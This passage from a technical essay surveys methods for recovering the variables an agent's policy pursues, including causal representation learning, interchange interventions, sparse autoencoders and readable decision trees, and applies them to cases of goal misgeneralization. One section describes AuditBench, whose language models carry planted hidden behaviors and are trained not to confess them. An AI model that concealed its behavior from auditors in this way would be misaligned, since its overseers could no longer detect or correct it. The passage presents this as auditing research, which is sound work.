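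One version of CITRIS reached an average R² of 0.96 on rendered images of a teapot. R² is the share of a true latent's variation that the recovered variables can predict. The six latents included the teapot's position, its rotation and the color of the lighting. With seven different object shapes, the average R² was 0.89. A version that started from a separately trained image encoder reached 0.98 in both cases.

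*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that the learner be given the targets. The learner observes an action, such as the movement of a robot arm, and must infer which latents the action affected. The main assumption is that each latent follows exactly two rules, one when the agent interacts with it and one when the agent doesn't.

This assumption lets the learner rule out the rotated variables. Suppose an interaction raises the mean of the latent it affects from 0 to 1. Across the four possible combinations of interactions, z1 and z2 each have two possible means. After a 45-degree rotation, z1′ has means of 0, 0.71 and 1.41, and z2′ has means of −0.71, 0 and 0.71. Each rotated variable has three possible means, so neither fits a model with only two rules.

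For any two latents, the agent must sometimes interact with one and not the other, and the interactions' effects must vary enough with the latents' values or with the earlier state. If the interactions don't depend on the earlier state, as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 well-chosen actions can be enough for K latents, which is 5 actions for 10 latents and 6 for 20.

CoinRun logs don't satisfy these conditions, because the character cannot move the coin or the end of the level. Logs from the keys-and-chests game are more promising, because the agent's moves remove keys and open chests at different times. Whether the variables behind an agent's goal can be identified from its experience therefore depends partly on what the agent can change.

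*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) aims to recover human-interpretable concepts rather than the environment's underlying causes. It defines these concepts formally, proves that sufficiently diverse data can identify them, and tests the approach on synthetic data and large language models. Concepts may be more useful than underlying causes for describing a proxy goal in words, but a policy can follow a feature that no human would recognize as a concept.

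### A test in a real light tunnel

Researchers usually test these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests them on a real physical device instead. A light source with adjustable red, green and blue levels shines down a tunnel, through two rotating polarizing filters, to a camera. The true latents are the three color levels and the two filter angles. A computer sets all five, so the researchers know their true values for every image.

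Their main comparison used a contrastive method, which learns by distinguishing interventional data from passive data. The method assumes a linear latent model with Gaussian noise and a noiseless nonlinear mixing function. They drew the five settings from a model of that kind and, for each setting, added one intervention that shifted its mean. The dataset had 10,000 images from each intervention and 10,000 passive ones, for a total of 60,000.

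They scored the method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the highest average absolute correlation possible when each true latent is paired with a different recovered variable. A perfect score is 1. They also counted how many arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the recovered graph.

As a control, they replaced the tunnel with a noise-free simulator, a small neural network trained to produce similar images from the same five settings. They ran the method from five random starting points on each set of images.

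| Images | Average MCC | Average errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Real tunnel | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Noise-free simulator | 0.891 | 2.0 |

A graph with five nodes has at most ten arrows, so 7.6 errors leave very little of the right structure. The graphs also differed greatly between the real runs. The images did contain the necessary information, because a network trained with the true settings as labels could reliably recover those settings from the images.

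Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, and the camera adds its own noise, which the filters make stronger or weaker relative to the signal. Noise seems the most likely explanation, since the settings came from the same kind of model in both cases and the simulator's pictures looked much like the real ones.

CITRIS did badly even on simulated data, where its R² for matching each recovered variable to its own latent was 0.12, compared with 0.09 on real data. The researchers left out a step from the original work that uses the true latents to choose the best model, because nobody would have those in practice. This may account for part of the gap between these scores and the 0.96 on rendered teapots. The researchers also could not rule out that a different network design would have worked.

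A third method compared pairs of views that share some latent variables. It recovered the colors from camera images and light sensor readings, but not the filter angles, even when one of the two views was a nearly perfect reading of the angle. The part of the network that processed the images had failed to extract the angle.

The tunnel is far simpler than most environments in which people train agents, so the methods' failure there suggests that investigators cannot yet treat them as ready-made tools. Success would have been less informative because, as Gamella and colleagues rightly warn, it would not have guaranteed success elsewhere.

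### More realistic images

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, tested a wider range of methods on detailed simulated scenes of people, physical processes, robots and traffic. They generated many of the scenes without trying to satisfy any method's assumptions, so the tests are closer to the situation of an investigator who doesn't know the latents. The averages below are for three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and light passing between materials.

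| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the true latents as labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Here R² measures how well all the recovered variables together predict the true latents, so a method can score well without separating the latents from one another. The contrastive and multiview methods aim only to recover groups of latents, and they did that well.

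A high R² with a low MCC makes a goal harder to describe. Some function of the recovered variables may express the policy's goal, but no single recovered variable corresponds to one thing in the environment. Setting one to a new value would change several true latents at once, in proportions the modeler didn't choose.

Better data does improve the results. The sufficient-change method needs 2n + 1 environments to recover n changing latents, and the original scenes had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. When they gave it wrong environment labels for another set of images, its R² fell to −6.77, far worse than predicting the average every time. On two sets of videos, none of the five methods they tried had an MCC above 0.26.

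### The environment's variables and the policy's

Even a perfect method would recover the variables that produced the images, which are not necessarily the ones the policy responds to.

Suppose a method recovered the hue and brightness of every object. The invented policy compares green-channel values, which depend on both. For pure, unfaded colors, the green value is proportional to brightness, and at a given brightness it is highest for hues from yellow to cyan and zero for hues from blue to red. The recovered variables would therefore determine the green value, and a goal that the "yellow or not yellow" diagram was too coarse to express could be written as a combination of named variables. That would be progress, but the investigator would still have to discover that the policy uses this combination and not one of countless others.

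The light tunnel has a similar combination, the difference between its filters' angles, which affects how much they dim the light. Each separate angle shows up only in reflections near the edge of the image. An agent rewarded for bright images would have reason to track the difference, which is not one of the five latents.

A policy may also respond to something that the method sets aside. In one CITRIS experiment, based on the video game Pong, the interventions never changed the score, so the method was supposed to put the score in its leftover group. But an agent could still respond to the score on the screen, just as the agent in the keys-and-chests game sometimes chased the pictures of keys it had already collected.

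### Grouping images by their effect

An alternative is to start from the behavior of interest and ask which differences between images matter to it. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) develops this idea for an image I and a target behavior T. It sorts all possible images into classes in two ways:

- In the observational grouping, two images belong together if T is equally probable when each of them occurs naturally, so P(T | I) is the same.
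- In the causal grouping, two images belong together if T is equally probable when an experimenter presents each of them, so P(T | do(I)) is the same.

The causal class of an image is then a new variable, which the method has constructed without anyone naming it.

The two groupings can differ when something outside the image affects the behavior. Suppose I is a driver's view of the road and T is whether the driver brakes. A red light in the image causes braking. Rain leaves streaks on the windshield, and its sound on the roof makes the driver brake more often. The observational grouping has four classes, one for each combination of light color and the presence or absence of streaks. If an experimenter adds streaks to the view in dry weather and the driver ignores them, the causal grouping has only two classes, one for each light color.

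The paper's Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that this pattern is almost universal. The observational grouping may split a causal class, but except in a set of cases with measure zero, it never merges images from different causal classes. An investigator can therefore use passive data to find the observational classes, then test one image from each class instead of testing every image. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to cases in which the effect must also be grouped, and it gives a corresponding procedure that merges observational classes found to have the same effect.

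As with faithfulness, the "measure zero" exception is less reassuring for a system that someone has tuned to produce exact equalities.

### Applying the method to a policy

For a trained policy, the behavior is the action, and the experiment is very easy to run because the investigator can feed any image to the network and read off the probability of each action. If the policy has no memory, nothing outside the image affects those probabilities, so the observational and causal groupings are identical.

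The result may be trivial. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) gives the general rule for the observational grouping, which treats two values of a cause as equivalent if they give every value of the effect the same probability. When the effect is the policy's next action, this rule puts all the screens on which the policy goes left into one class and all the screens on which it goes right into another. These classes restate the policy's rule for acting and don't show whether it went left for the coin or for the wall.

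The grouping is more informative if the investigator groups objects instead of whole screens and compares their effects across many situations. For example, suppose the green-channel policy chooses at random when two objects have equal green values. Each entry below is the probability that the policy takes the row's object over the column's object.

| Object | Rival is red | Rival is dark yellow | Rival is pure yellow | Rival is cyan |
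|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark yellow | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure yellow | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cyan | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Pure yellow and cyan have identical rows, so they belong in one class, while red and cyan belong in different classes. The policy, not the designers, groups the colors this way. With many more colors, the classes would correspond to levels of the green channel, even if the investigator had not thought of that channel beforehand.

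The investigator still had to choose objects as the things to compare and color as the property to vary. If every object had been a square, the table could not have shown a preference for circles. Real networks also rarely assign exactly the same action probabilities to two images, so the investigator must decide how large a difference to ignore, and this decision affects the number of classes.

Varying the rivals and their positions shows whether the policy follows "take this object" or "go left", but not whether it takes an object for its own sake or as a means to something else. Kenton and colleagues' intervention test addresses that second question, but it usually requires retraining, which uses up much of the compute the method would otherwise save.

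### Detecting a variable that combines two causes

Modelers can sometimes also use data to find that a variable already in the diagram is a poor one. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) study variables such as total cholesterol, whose components have different effects. They call such a variable ill-defined when it is listed with variables for which this difference matters.

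In their example, HDL and LDL are components of total cholesterol that vary independently. HDL causes disease 1 and LDL causes disease 2. A researcher has records only of total cholesterol and the two diseases. Each disease is correlated with total cholesterol, and the diseases are independent of each other. But among patients with the same total cholesterol, the diseases are related, because a patient with more HDL must have less LDL.

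Standard algorithms map this pattern to two causes with a common effect, so they would output a graph in which the diseases cause high cholesterol. Independence tests alone cannot detect the mistake, because a true common effect would produce the same pattern.

Casini and colleagues look instead at the sources of random variation. If the diseases caused total cholesterol, total cholesterol would normally also have noise of its own. If it is just the sum of HDL and LDL, it has none, because it shares one of its two sources of variation with disease 1 and the other with disease 2. They prove that the pattern of dependence, together with the absence of separate noise, is enough to conclude that the middle variable is ill-defined and has exactly two components.

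Finding the sources requires a technique such as independent component analysis, which again needs non-Gaussian data. The test can also easily fail, because measurement error or a third component that affects neither disease would look like noise belonging to total cholesterol itself. If the researcher has records of only one disease, the method can narrow the possibilities but may not determine whether the variable is ill-defined.

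The same reasoning could help with trained agents, where the investigator has the advantage of knowing the order of events. Suppose an investigator varies the red and green channels of objects independently, but the diagram records only each object's total brightness across the two. One agent responds to the red channel and another to the green. Over many objects, the agents' choices are independent, but among objects with equal brightness they are related. An algorithm without timing information would infer that the choices caused the brightness. They can't have, because the investigator set the brightness before either agent acted. If the agents ran separately, some other property of the objects must have influenced both choices.

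## Reading variables out of the trained network

Causal representation learning recovers variables from an agent's environment, but the policy may respond to different ones. Looking inside the policy's network is more direct. A researcher can record every number the network computes, change any of them, and see how the later layers' outputs change. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that people who study the brain can only imagine having such access. They also argue that access alone would not be an explanation.

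The methods differ mainly in what the researcher has to supply beforehand. Several require a variable that someone has already named, which is a serious drawback when the variable is missing from the causal graph.

### Probes

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some variable from one layer's activations. The researcher chooses the variable and supplies its correct value for every training example. To probe the CoinRun agent for the coin's position, for instance, someone must first record where the coin is on thousands of screens. If the probe predicts the position accurately on new screens, the layer contains information about the coin's position.

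The network may not use the information that a probe finds. The coin is visible on the screen, so the early layers are likely to carry its position whether or not it affects the agent's choices. In the original levels, where the coin is always at the end, a probe for the coin may instead be reading the position of the end of the level.

A powerful probe can also compute the variable on its own from whatever the layer contains. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, review attempts to deal with this, including limiting how much a probe can memorize and measuring how its accuracy grows with its complexity. They say researchers never settled the question.

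### An interchange intervention, step by step

A researcher can test whether a network uses some information by changing that information inside the network and observing the output. An interchange intervention does this by running the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. The researcher must supply an algorithm with named intermediate variables to predict the effect of each swap.

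Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a tiny network that computes "P and Q". The proposed algorithm copies P into a variable V1 and Q into a variable V2, then returns true if both are true. The network has two hidden neurons:

H1 = 0.94P − 0.34Q and H2 = 0.34P + 0.94Q

It returns true if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above zero, so it gets all four inputs right:

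| P | Q | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Suppose the researcher's hypothesis is that H1 does the job of V1 and H2 does the job of V2. One test of it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, P = 0 and Q = 1.
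2. Run it on a source input, P = 1 and Q = 1, and record H1, which is 0.60.
3. Run the base input again, but set H1 to 0.60 and leave H2 at 0.94. The total is −0.26, so the network returns false.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. V1 becomes true and V2 was already true, so the algorithm returns true.

The network's answer differs from the algorithm's, so the hypothesis is wrong, even though the network never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs. The two agree on the other 15 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source for this swap, so a researcher who tried only a few could easily have missed the failure.

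The mistake was to assume that each variable has a neuron to itself. Rotating the two activations by 20 degrees gives new coordinates:

Y1 = 0.94H1 + 0.34H2 = P and Y2 = −0.34H1 + 0.94H2 = Q

If the researcher swaps Y1 instead of H1 and rotates back, the base input gets H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28, and the network returns true, as predicted. All 16 swaps now agree. The share of swaps that agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy, rises from 94% to 100%.

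### Searching for the rotation

In a larger network, nobody can guess the right rotation. Geiger and Wu's team therefore proposed distributed alignment search, which keeps the network fixed and uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes as many swaps as possible match the algorithm's predictions.

The researcher still has to supply the algorithm, the layer to search, and the number of dimensions for each variable. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of dimensions too, but the algorithm remains a human guess. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test.

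Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs whether the pairs have the same relation (both match or neither does). In the first hidden layer, the search found separate subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", with 100% accuracy in the best case. When they required each variable to have its own group of neurons, the best result from an exhaustive search was 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

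Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. But that subspace could be divided further, and one part of it behaved like the identity of a single word in about 97% of swaps. The network had apparently stored the two words side by side, and the relation between them followed from that. The same check on the matching-pairs network gave only chance results, so that network did seem to represent the relation itself.

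BERT encoded a finer variable than the one the researchers named, and the first test did not detect it. They found it because they already had that specific variable in mind and looked for it.

A similar difficulty would arise with CoinRun. Suppose the network's behavior depends on a subspace that encodes the end of the level. A researcher tests the algorithm "find the coin, then go there" using only the original levels. When the researcher swaps in the subspace's value from a source level, the agent goes to where that level ends, which is also where its coin is. Every swap matches the algorithm's prediction, so the researcher labels the subspace "coin". Levels with a moved coin would expose the error, but running the agent on those levels would already reveal the misgeneralization.

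Activity that the search does not assign to a named variable goes into a leftover subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version in which this subspace is supposed to hold only activity with no effect on behavior. If a missing variable affects behavior, the algorithm's predictions should fail, but only on inputs where that variable changes independently of the named ones.

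### Features that nobody has named

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a named variable. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a small number of active units. An encoder turns x into unit activations f1, f2, and so on, none of them negative. Each unit has a direction dᵢ of length 1, and the reconstruction is the weighted sum of these directions:

x̂ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ

(Most versions also add a constant.) In the standard form, training minimizes

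loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes total unit activity, which keeps most units at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate each unit and tries to name it.

The researcher needs no labels but must choose the layer, the number of units, λ and the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues list this kind of work among the methods that rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces.

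The loss can also favor units that are awkward for studying goals. Suppose a layer represents "yellow" by adding (1, 0) to its activations and "gem" by adding (0, 1). In the training data, every gem is yellow, but some yellow objects are lines. A yellow line then produces (1, 0) and a yellow gem produces (1, 1). Two possible pairs of units both reconstruct these activations perfectly:

| Directions of the two units | Penalty for a yellow line | Penalty for a yellow gem |
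|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | λ | 2λ |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | λ | 1.41λ |

The second pair has the lower loss, so training selects for it. Its first unit looks like a "yellow" unit because it is active for every yellow line, but it is inactive when the agent sees a yellow gem. Researchers call this feature absorption. An investigator who monitored that unit while the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line might conclude that yellow had nothing to do with the choice.

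A larger autoencoder can have a related problem, feature splitting. If lines and keys also have directions of their own and there are enough units, using separate units for yellow lines, yellow gems and yellow keys gives a lower penalty than combining a general "yellow" unit with a unit for each shape. In general, n perpendicular features of equal strength that occur together incur n times the penalty of one feature if each has its own unit, but only √n times if they share one.

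Changing the number of units or the mix of inputs can produce a different list of units, so no single list is canonical. Features that always occur together in training, such as the coin and the end wall in CoinRun, are especially likely to share a unit.

Some newer work looks for a whole causal model without starting from named variables. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports a test on a simulated linear system of 64 variables and 6 underlying factors. The method recovered the factors with an average R² of 0.89, and 0.87 on data with interventions it had not seen in training. With nonlinear functions, it could recover each factor only up to an arbitrary one-to-one relabeling of its values. That may be enough to show that a policy uses some factor, but a person would still have to work out what the factor is.

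### A network that seeks cheese and a corner

One of the most detailed studies of a goal inside a reinforcement learning agent examines a network that Langosco's team had trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

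In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first examined the mouse's behavior in about 5,000 mazes that had a square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4%.

One of the three was the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese. The shorter this distance, the more the cheese attracted the mouse, even after accounting for the number of steps the mouse would have to walk around the walls. So "cheese" and "corner" are both incomplete descriptions of what this policy pursues. Its choice depends on a combination of positions that a modeler might not think to include.

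The researchers then looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Looking at pictures of these grids, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They proposed this variable themselves, without an automatic method. They knew to look for cheese, and the layout of the channels made it easy to see.

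To test the channels, the researchers ran the network on one maze with the values of these 11 channels copied from a run on another. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the dividing square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the channels carry the position of the cheese. They seem to carry something else too, because otherwise the second figure should have been zero.

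### How far the edits redirected the mouse

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of 32,768 activations. When they set a single activation in one channel to a high value, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Editing the channels did not work everywhere, and squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. To measure this, the researchers calculated the typical probability that the network gave to each correct step on the way to a target square, then averaged over all squares. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also use information about the cheese that does not pass through these channels.

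A second kind of edit used a "cheese vector", the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector while the mouse was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse toward the corner when added but had no effect when subtracted.

If these vectors controlled how strongly the policy favored each target, adding and subtracting them should both have worked. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may have changed what the network detected without changing what it preferred.

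### A policy that is readable by construction

Another option is to train a policy that people can read from the start. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained decision trees directly by reinforcement learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an action.

One test used DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal and the lava were always in the same places. The agent saw the 3-by-3 block of squares around it, and each question in the tree was whether a certain object was at a certain position in that block.

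The tree solved the training level consistently, but reading it showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. It kept an empty square on its left, which on this level meant following the wall, and it avoided stepping into lava but had no rule for getting around it. Marton predicted from this that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it got stuck when the goal and lava moved. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that included tests for the goal, and the agent solved the changed levels.

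This is the clearest example of a researcher finding an unintended rule without first guessing it. But the tree's inputs were already named objects in named positions. If the input had been raw pixels, the tree would have tested the brightness of individual pixels and been much harder to read.

Trees can also be worse at the task. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Marton's trees scored −57 on average, compared with 241 for an ordinary neural network. Trees fitted to the behavior of a trained network, a common alternative, scored −150 at best in the same game. A tree that plays so much worse than the network cannot reliably reveal the network's goal.

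### Planted behaviors in language models

Researchers rarely know the true goal of a large network, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. One solution is to plant a behavior and see whether an auditor can discover it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models that have hidden behaviors, some subtle and some obvious, and are trained not to confess them.

The auditor was an AI agent given different sets of tools. White-box tools used the internal activations of the model under investigation, while black-box tools used only its answers. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box ones. The most effective tools had other models write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Several tools that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful.

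Models that had learned their behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Better training against confessing also made models harder to audit.

These results are discouraging for anyone who expects to settle what a network is pursuing by looking inside it. But they cover only one kind of auditor, and a person might use the same tools better. The benchmark also tests an easier problem than a missing variable, because someone had to describe each behavior in words before planting it, so a suitable description always existed for the auditor to find.

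### Fitting almost any algorithm to a network

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction also allows more flexible maps between a network and an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that performs it. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
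- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and choose new activations that make the network produce that output. The map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to be able to produce the result.

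This matters for goal misgeneralization because the algorithms "go to the coin" and "go to the end" produce the same actions in the original CoinRun levels. If the agent's actions there match both, and the other assumptions hold, some map will align the network perfectly with either one. Perfect accuracy would then give no evidence of which goal the agent had learned.

The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences about two people, such as Juana and Kristi. If Kristi gives something away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm they tested had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, they reached perfect accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

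The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. Rotations and similar linear maps followed the model's progress more closely. They sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, though, so they may have been performing part of the task themselves.

### Several explanations of one small network

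Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every possibility. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes the XOR of two inputs. They tried two strategies.

One strategy is to find a part of the network that can do the task by itself and then interpret its neurons. In one test, 85 such parts made no errors. They averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

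The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as alignment search does. In a test of just two algorithms, 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons gave perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms passed, although they compute xor through different intermediate steps.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Checking every possibility was not feasible in a network that recognized handwritten digits, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that worked.

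Xor may be an unusually bad case because it has only four inputs, so two explanations that agree on all four have few chances to differ. A policy operates in an enormous range of situations, and two accounts of its goal will usually disagree in some of them, but this helps only if the investigator tests the situations where they disagree.

### Restricted maps, new inputs and new predictions

The most common reply to Sutter's theorem is to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard build this restriction into the definition, so that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of maps. They use a circuit for the matching-pairs task to show the danger of allowing too broad a class. One part of the circuit records whether the first pair matches, and another records the final answer. No part records whether the second pair matches, but a map could still "find" that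 variable by comparing the two recorded values.

Restricting the search to linear encodings has reasonable support. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks have done so. Sutter and colleagues are more doubtful and cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. If they are right, a search limited to rotations could miss the variable that a policy's goal depends on.

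Even a search over rotations can succeed by chance. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running their search on networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at 50% in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because the search then had much more random structure to choose from. An investigator can run the same control on an untrained copy of a policy and distrust any variable the search also finds there.

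Sutter's flexible maps did well on held-out examples of the usual kind, but their accuracy was low on sentences with names that were not in the maps' training data. The held-out inputs must therefore differ from the training data in a relevant way. Tests for a suspected goal need situations in which the rival goals lead to different actions.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the system's behavior and lets people control it. This seems right for goals when the descriptions of a policy agree in every situation it could ever meet, because they would then be equally useful for safety. But descriptions can agree on everything tested so far and diverge later. Marton's wall-following tree is a good example of how to handle this, because reading its rule produced a falsifiable prediction about new levels.

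### Features that affect actions and features that serve as goals

Even a correctly identified variable may not be a goal. If a researcher replaced the CoinRun network's internal representation of a moving obstacle's position with a different one, the agent would probably jump at a different moment. The represented position affects the agent's actions, but the agent is not trying to reach the obstacle.

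Geiger, Harding and Icard summarize three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. Parts of a network that encode an obstacle's position and the cheese's position could both meet all three conditions, so the conditions do not distinguish what a policy detects from what it pursues.

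The difference is in how a feature's effect varies with the situation. A feature that only triggers an action, such as a right turn, should have much the same effect everywhere. If a feature marks the policy's target location, changing it should produce whatever actions lead to the new location, and those depend on the walls. The edited cheese channels partly pass this test, since the mouse reached the new target in several different mazes. A researcher could also use a decoded variable as the target in MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, and check whether assuming that the policy pursues it predicts the policy's choices.

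Some policies may contain no goal variable to find. No node in Marton's first decision tree tested the goal's position, and no part of the tree represented a place to reach, but the agent reached the goal every time in training. Someone who searched the tree for a goal variable would find none, and could wrongly conclude that the agent was not following a proxy.

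## Judging a candidate variable and adding it to the diagram

An investigator who suspects that a policy follows the green channel must still decide whether "green-channel value" is a good variable for the diagram. The suspicion may come from unexplained variation in the policy's choices, grouping objects by their effects, or the network's activations. None of these sources guarantees that the variable will work in the diagram once it has arrows going in and out.

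Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, notes that many methods of causal inference lead to different conclusions about the same system when researchers describe it with different variables. He assumes that some choices are better for causal analysis and defends several criteria for making them. Good variables are ones that people can measure and change, preferably one at a time. The causal relationships between them hold across a wide range of conditions and are few enough that most pairs of variables need no arrow.

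These criteria mostly apply to a set of variables as a whole. Total cholesterol, for example, is a problem only when the set also includes a variable such as heart disease, which its components affect differently.

### What counts as a possible value

Kenton and colleagues similarly advise modelers to choose a variable's values so that they cover every possible outcome and no two can occur together. Different variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

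McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that what counts as possible depends on what the modeler is prepared to vary. A variable for the color of a bell pepper could list the whole visible spectrum or only the colors that peppers come in. Or suppose a railway line divides into two tracks. If there can be only one train, "the left track is occupied" rules out "the right track is occupied", so the two can't be separate variables, but they can be if there could have been a second train. McDonald calls such a set of background possibilities a modal profile, and argues that a model is accurate only relative to one.

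The invented policy from earlier takes whichever object has the higher green value. A modeler who had seen only its training levels might list "yellow" and "red" as the possible colors. That list is complete for training but not for a world with cyan objects. The modeler can make it complete everywhere, without learning anything new, by replacing "red" with "not yellow". The revised variable meets both requirements on values, but the policy still responds differently to red and cyan.

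### Interventions that identify an effect

Dong's account of well-defined interventions does detect this problem. For Dong, an intervention on X is well defined for studying X's effect on Y if it meets two conditions. The effect must be reasonably definite under conceivable ideal interventions, and the researcher must be able to work it out from the intervention actually available. An ideal intervention overrides X's usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is statistically independent of Y's other causes.

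The ideal intervention doesn't have to be practical, but its effect must be well defined. Nobody can double the distance between the Earth and the Moon, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to calculate how the tides would change. Making an object "not yellow" fails this requirement even though anyone can repaint an object, because the effect on the policy's choice depends on the new color.

As in the cholesterol case, whether a variable is a good cause depends on the effect of interest. "Not yellow" is a good cause of the designers' reward, since taking any object that isn't yellow earns nothing, but it isn't a good cause of the policy's choice. The investigator should therefore keep the old color variable when adding the new one.

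An object's green value and its full color, with all three channel values, are both well defined as variables, because each has a definite effect on the choice. The green value is singled out because it is the coarsest description of an object that still has a definite effect on what the policy takes. For example, the policy treats cyan and white alike, since both have a green value of 255. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a pigeon pecks at anything red. "The food was scarlet" is enough to explain a peck, but "the food was red" explains it better, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson food too.

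### Green, grue and translated variables

Even when a set of variables is well-behaved, a different set can describe the same facts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for ordinary predicates. *Counterfactuals and Grue* defines an emerald as grue if it is either green and observed or blue and unobserved. Every emerald anyone has observed was both green and grue, yet we expect unobserved ones to be green.

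Whether the definition of a word mentions observation depends on which words the speaker starts with, so this is not enough reason to dismiss "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue and observed, or green and unobserved) would define "green" as "grue and observed, or bleen and unobserved", and could object to "green" on the same grounds.

Eberhardt (2016) asks the same question about causal variables in *Green and Grue Causal Variables*. Spirtes had shown that two sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe one causal system equally well. Eberhardt extends this result to linear structural equation models in general and explores how far interventions or a preference for simplicity could help choose between the sets.

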